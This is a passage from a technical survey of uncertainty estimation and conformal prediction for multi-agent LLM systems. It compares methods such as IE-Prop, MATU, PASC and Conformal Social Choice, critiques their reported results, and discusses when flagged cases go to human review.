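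The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MedQA, IE-Prop had a higher AUROC than a classifier given only the receiver's text and uncertainty in 46 of 54 comparisons, by about 0.05 on average. To test whether risk from agents before the sender matters, Ganguly and colleagues replaced each sender's propagated risk with its local risk. In systems where the agents work in a line, mean AUROC was 0.655 with propagated risk and 0.631 with local risk, and propagated risk did better in all nine combinations of benchmark and model. This is the most direct evidence so far that following risk over several hand-offs adds information, though the gain is small.

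How IE-Prop compares with PropUQ-MAS depends on the size of the model. IE-Prop did better in 42 of the same 54 comparisons, but with the 4-billion-parameter model each method won nine of eighteen. With that model, PropUQ-MAS tended to do better when the local score came from token probabilities. For agents in a line on GSM8K, with entropy as the score, it reached 0.783 against IE-Prop's 0.723. With the smallest model and sequence probability, PropUQ-MAS scored 0.382 against 0.660, which suggests that the rule depends on a decent local score. When IE-Prop was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, seven of nine comparisons showed no clear difference.

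It is also unclear why IE-Prop works. If the two effects stood for right and wrong senders, giving the model each sender's true state should produce better predictions than giving it the opposite state. It did for agents in a line, but in the other two arrangements the opposite state gave better predictions, by 0.050 and 0.283 in AUROC. Extra training on the senders' true labels fixed this but left the accuracy of the deployed method almost unchanged. The objection to the older rule is still logically valid, but it may have little to do with the gains in these experiments.

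IE-Prop is also less convenient than PropUQ-MAS. Ganguly and colleagues designed it for completed runs, since it takes the receiver's reply as input along with the message, and it needs labelled runs for training. PropUQ-MAS needs no training and can flag a doubtful message before the next agent uses it.

### Comparing whole runs, or linking related steps

Running the whole system several times avoids the need for acceptance weights. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Every Response Counts*, did this with a method called MATU. They ran each task ten times and converted every step into a vector that represents its meaning. They then arranged the vectors in an array and approximated it using a small number of shared patterns. The approximation error is the uncertainty score, which is low when the runs resemble each other.

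MATU beat the other methods in Chen and colleagues' tests, with AUROC values between 0.55 and 0.75 on three question-answering benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the strongest model they used, the range was 0.56 to 0.68. The method detects when agents take different routes to the same answer, which a comparison of final answers would miss. But like other measures of agreement, it can't detect an error that all ten runs share. It also gives only one number for the whole system, so it can't identify which message caused a problem.

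Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-8B on MedQA, with the agents arranged in a line. MATU scored 0.718 and took 41 seconds per question, while their rule, using sequence probability, scored 0.842 and took 1.3 seconds. They had to reimplement MATU, so the difference in time is more reliable than the difference in accuracy.

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RUPA, which returns to a single agent but replaces the line of steps with a graph. RUPA links each step to the one just before it and to earlier steps that it repeats, continues or responds to. The uncertainty a step inherits is a weighted average over its links, so two copies of the same doubt don't add up as they do in PropUQ-MAS. However, RUPA adds this average to the step's own uncertainty, so the result can exceed 1 and isn't a probability.

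On three benchmarks with MiniMax-M2.7, a large open model, RUPA reached a mean AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier method. With random links, it fell to 0.681, so the choice of links matters. Ma and colleagues also used the score to choose among several possible actions at each step. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the success rate on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 to 21.3%, from 10.5% with random choice. RUPA hasn't been shown to work across several agents, but its links could in principle run between them.

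### Probabilities that can't all be right

All these methods take the agents' scores one at a time, but scores can also contradict each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with four specialists, each estimating the probability that the largest flotation of a US AI start-up in 2026 will come from a particular sector. The four sectors cover every possibility and don't overlap, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.50. No specialist made a visible mistake, because none of them saw the other three questions.

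Kotawala measures the problem as the distance from the stated probabilities $p$ to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. When $m$ probabilities should sum to 1, this distance is normally

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\left|\sum_i p_i-1\right|}{\sqrt m}$$

which is about 0.75 here. The nearest consistent set also serves as a repair. In 1,876 groups of related questions put to four LLMs, the combined answers were inconsistent in 33 to 94% of cases, depending on how the questions were related. Telling the models how the questions fitted together didn't solve the problem, and neither did asking another LLM to combine the answers.

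The agents' confidence levels in the painters' problem fail the same kind of test. The math agent is 80% sure of 47.25 and the code agent is 95% sure of 189. The two answers can't both be right, so these probabilities should sum to at most 100%. The nearest consistent pair is 42.5% for 47.25 and 57.5% for 189, which favours 189, the right answer. PropUQ-MAS has no term for this conflict.

The test works only if someone has specified in advance how the questions are related. That is easy for two different answers to the same sum, but harder for two paragraphs about a company's finances. Consistency is also a weak requirement, because four specialists who each say 25% will always pass, whether or not they know anything.

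### Doubt that agents can remove

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) questions the practice of combining step uncertainties by weighted averages. Its example is an agent that books flights. The agent's uncertainty is high at first because it doesn't know the traveller's dates or budget. It asks, the traveller answers, a database confirms the seats, and the agent can then book with good reason to be confident. A method that carries the early uncertainty forward would penalise the agent for asking.

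They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and averaged the agent's uncertainty over all its turns. This average predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69. The result fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since poor estimates at each turn would also produce it.

PropUQ-MAS also has a version of this problem. Suppose a fourth agent in the revenue example, with a risk of 0.05, independently checks the figure and confirms it. The writer now has better grounds for its answer. But each extra sender multiplies the probability of being right by a number no greater than 1, so if the writer fully accepts the confirmation, its risk rises from 0.287 to 0.323. The check can lower the risk only indirectly, by reducing the writer's local uncertainty or its acceptance of the other message. IE-Prop can give a confirmation a negative effect on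 the estimated risk if its training runs contain enough cases to learn one from.

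## Conformal prediction for whole systems of agents

The risk estimates calculated along the network of messages can rank outputs, but they don't guarantee that outputs with an estimated risk of 10% will be wrong 10% of the time. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by returning a set of candidate answers, the *prediction set*, instead of a single answer with an error probability. The user chooses a target in advance for the *coverage*, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

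### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that played no part in training the model. Suppose we have nine multiple-choice questions with known answers and want 80% coverage. For each question, we take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. In order, the nine scores are:

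0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.44, 0.62, 0.91

With $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.62. For a new question, we keep every answer that scores 0.62 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 38%. If the model gives A 48%, B 41% and C 11%, the set contains A and B. If it gives A 90%, the set contains only A. If no answer reaches 38%, the set is empty.

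This works under *exchangeability*, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and new cases wouldn't change their joint distribution. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among the ten scores. It is within the threshold if it is one of the eight smallest, which happens 80% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard proof. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that coverage also can't exceed $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$ if no two scores are equal.

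Coverage is an average over cases, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular case. A method with 90% coverage might include the right answer for all of the easiest 80% of questions but for only half of the hardest 20%. Similarly, when a set contains only one answer, that answer does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

### Why separate guarantees don't add up

Coverage compounds like single-step accuracy. If three agents each return a set with 90% coverage and their misses are independent, all three sets contain the right answer in only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of cases. Without independence, this joint coverage can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, by the Fréchet bounds.

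The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate among the stages. For 90% joint coverage over three stages, each stage may miss in 3.33% of cases, so each needs 96.7% coverage. The misses can't affect more than 10% of cases in total, however they overlap. But if all three stages tend to miss on the same cases, joint coverage will be close to 96.7% and the prediction sets will be larger than necessary.

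*PASC* (Kotte, May 2026) gives a more direct method. For each calibration case, it keeps only the largest score from any stage, such as 0.70 when the three scores are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. All the stages' scores are within a common threshold exactly when the largest score is, so one ordinary calibration of the largest scores covers the whole system and accounts for any dependence between stages. The guarantee requires knowing the correct output for every stage of every calibration case. The scores also need comparable scales, or one stage may set the threshold for all the others.

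Kotte tested this on a pipeline of language-processing components, not LLM agents. The first component finds names in news text, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns a type such as "person". Kotte used 1,000 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. The table gives the joint coverage.

| Target | Separate calibration | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
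| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

The 96.4% coverage at the 90% target is well above the paper's own upper bound, which is about 90.1% for 1,000 calibration cases. The paper presents this coverage as an advantage because the average prediction set was no larger than with Bonferroni.

Tied scores are a plausible explanation. The upper bound assumes no ties, and *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that ties at the threshold can push coverage above it. PASC's coverage was the same at the 95% and 90% targets and did not vary over five random splits of the data, as expected if many cases shared the threshold score. The third component's scores also cluster around two values. Kotte doesn't report how many scores were tied, so this remains an inference.

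Ties can't explain the 76.6% at the 80% target, because they only add coverage. Chance may account for some of the shortfall, but the calibration and test data also seem to differ. At the 90% target, the first component alone covered 86.0% of test cases, compared with 90.2% when Kotte mixed the two sets of data and split them again at random. The first component's shortfall is enough to account for the 86.5% with separate calibration, so we can't infer much from that figure about whether errors build up over the stages.

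The scores are a more serious problem. Kotte's theorem is about the score of the *right* output, but the experiment's formulas score the tag the model predicted and the entry it ranked first, so a confident mistake would count as covered. If the experiment followed those formulas, its figures measure how often the least confident component stayed within its usual range, not how often the sets contained the right answers. The reasoning about the largest score is still valid, but this experiment doesn't test it properly.

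### Stages that nobody can calibrate together

PASC needs scores from all stages on the same cases, which may be impossible to get when the stages come from different vendors. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, examines what can still be proved without those shared scores. The test system was closer to a system of agents, in which an LLM classified network traffic and a second step identified the attack variant. With the Bonferroni correction, joint coverage averaged 92.7% across six open models and two datasets, against a 90% target.

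Li also tried to prove a tighter bound by measuring how often the two stages failed on the same cases. With access to both stages and a large enough sample, the bound was 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni. Combining separate certificates for each stage with a limit on their overlap gave a bound only 0.6% tighter than Bonferroni on average. So when nobody can examine the stages together, Bonferroni is nearly as good as anything Li found.

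Changing the dataset did far more damage. When Li applied a classifier calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other, coverage fell to zero in all 12 tests, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time. Almost all the prediction sets were empty, so an operator would at least have noticed the failure.

Errors add up exactly in a cascade, which sends a question to a cheap model first and passes it to more expensive ones until one gives an answer confident enough to accept. At most one answer per question is accepted, so each wrong accepted answer comes from a single stage. If a model's answers are accepted on 10 of 100 questions and two are wrong, that model adds two percentage points to the total error. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to give each stage its own error budget. All three stages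 of its cascade stayed within their budgets on three benchmarks, but the total budget allowed wrong accepted answers on 45% of questions. Questions that every stage declines still get an answer, and errors in those answers don't count towards the budget. The method also requires the stages to be alternatives to each other, so it doesn't apply to agents that build on each other's work.

### Calibrating the outcome of a debate

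Calibrating only a system's final output avoids the problem of combining guarantees, and it requires one label per question and none for the stages. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) does this with a method called Conformal Social Choice. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated each question for four rounds, and in every round each model gave a probability for each option. The method averages these probabilities and applies split conformal prediction to the average to produce a set of answers, with a separate threshold for each round. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, the question goes to a full review.

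At a 95% target, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across ten datasets and four rounds. The three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. A system that stops when its agents agree would have acted on all of these errors. In 81.9% of these cases, the prediction set contained more than one answer, so a person would have had to decide.

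But the method also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the models agreed on the *right* answer, or about 1,095 needless flags against 480 useful ones. Both rates vary by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of wrong agreements and 95.9% of right ones, with sets that averaged nearly seven of the ten options. In maths, it flagged 11.4% of wrong agreements and 0.6% of right ones. The overall rate of 81.9% for wrong agreements is therefore high largely because the method flags almost everything in some subjects.

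Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rules do about as well. A rule that flags every case with a top average probability below 95% would have flagged 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones. Two tuned thresholds flagged 79.7% and 80.0% of the wrong ones. The conformal method adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the person who has to decide.

The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. Stopping the debate as soon as a set contains a single answer gives the system four chances to settle on a wrong one. With 95% coverage in each round, the right answer could be missing from at least one of the four sets in up to 20% of cases. Wang and colleagues tested this stopping rule but claim no guarantee for it. Among questions settled before the last round, the single answers were right in 90.0% to 96.8% of cases, depending on the subject. Law had the lowest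 accuracy, and only 6.2% of its questions ever reached a single answer.

The same approach works for numerical ratings. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines the rating intervals of several LLM judges and calibrates the combined interval on separate data, so the guarantee again applies to the group's result rather than to the individual judges.

### When peers change the scores

Calibrating the final output works only if the agents behave as they did during calibration. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They calibrated four open models on questions each model answered alone, then asked again with six simulated peers, as in Qu and colleagues' experiment. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When the peers disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

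Both conditions used the same questions but produced different scores. In the paper's illustration, calibration sets the prediction set to include every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading its peers' output, the model gives the right answer 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer. A common fix for mismatched data, giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, can't help when the questions are identical.

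When each model had its own threshold, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma had also been the hardest to mislead in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

Recalibrating on answers given under the same peer pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system could act without a person on 44.6% of questions when models answered alone, 9.2% under peer pressure with the old threshold, and 3.6% after recalibration. Peer pressure therefore caused most of the drop.

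This was also an extreme case, since every question came with six peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The failure applies to thresholds taken from agents tested alone. Wang and colleagues calibrated on the results of complete debates, so their thresholds already reflect how the agents usually influence each other. That influence can change when someone replaces an agent, rewrites a prompt or changes who reads whose messages, so a threshold may then stop being valid.

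### Guarantees for runs that can stop early

Most agents decide for themselves when to stop, so the number of turns varies. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with MiCP, which divides the permitted error rate among the turns. At each turn, a single model draws 15 answers, which MiCP groups by meaning. If the largest group is large enough, the run stops. Otherwise the model searches or reasons further, for up to three turns. The final set contains every group that passes a second threshold.

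The guarantee is that, with the chosen probability, the set contains the right answer if the model produced it in any of its samples, and the label "Can't Answer" otherwise. A model that never finds the right answer can therefore still satisfy the guarantee. The method adds the label to every set that reaches the last turn, so those sets automatically contain what the guarantee requires for questions beyond the model's ability.

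Coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly all tests. Runs were only modestly shorter, and the answer sets were often large. With Qwen3.5-9B on HotpotQA, runs averaged 2.56 turns instead of 3, and the sets averaged almost 11 answers. On MuSiQue, the sets averaged 43 answers, too many for a person to use as a shortlist. All the experiments used one model at a time, so they don't show whether the method works for several agents.

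A second method by the group behind Conformal Social Choice does allow a debate to stop early. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, limit the probability that the system acts on a wrong answer. After each round, the method describes the debate by two numbers, the highest average probability and its lead over the second highest. It finds the $k$ most similar calibration debates and calculates the share $\hat q$ in which the leading answer was right. It then subtracts two allowances to get a cautious estimate:

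$$L=\hat q-b-\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal K|/\delta)}{2k}}$$

$b$ allows for differences between the new debate and its neighbours, and the last term allows for chance. $T$ is the number of rounds, $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of values of $k$ tried, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the estimate is too high. The system acts once $L$ passes a threshold. If $L$ never passes it, a person decides.

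Split conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, but this also assumes that the allowance $b$ is large enough and that the two numbers leave out little that matters about the debate. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can reveal serious violations of these assumptions but can't prove that the assumptions hold.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the allowance for chance was at least 7.6 percentage points, even with 512 neighbours. With their other settings, the system could never act if the budget for wrong actions was below about 13%. Their budgets were much larger. For MMLU-Pro, the budget was 38%, and the system acted on 71.1% of questions and was wrong on 4.4% of all questions. That is 12% of the budget, but the debate's final answer was wrong on only 16% of questions, so a system that always acted on it would also have met the budget. When they tuned simpler thresholds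 to act equally often, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points. They claim that their method's advantage is letting the user set the limit before deployment instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

### Locating the decisive error

After a run fails, the user may want to know where it went wrong. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, build prediction sets of steps instead of answers. Each set is an unbroken stretch of the run that contains, with a chosen probability, the decisive error, meaning the earliest one from which the system can't recover. An LLM scores how likely each step is to be that error. The method then removes steps from the beginning of the run, the end or both, as far as a calibrated threshold allows. An unbroken stretch is easier for a person to check, and the system can restart from the first step in the stretch.

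The guarantee assumes that the run failed and that a single error was decisive. On 184 real runs with human labels, at an 80% target, the best version of the method removed about 31% of the steps a person would otherwise have to read.

Part of this performance probably comes from where errors tend to occur rather than from recognising them. With a scoring model barely better than chance (AUROC 0.519), removing steps from the end cut 64% to 71% of each run on test data in which most errors came early. When agents restarted from the beginning of the set, 68% to 77% of tasks succeeded, compared with 67% to 76% when they restarted from the single most suspicious step. The differences were within the margin of error.
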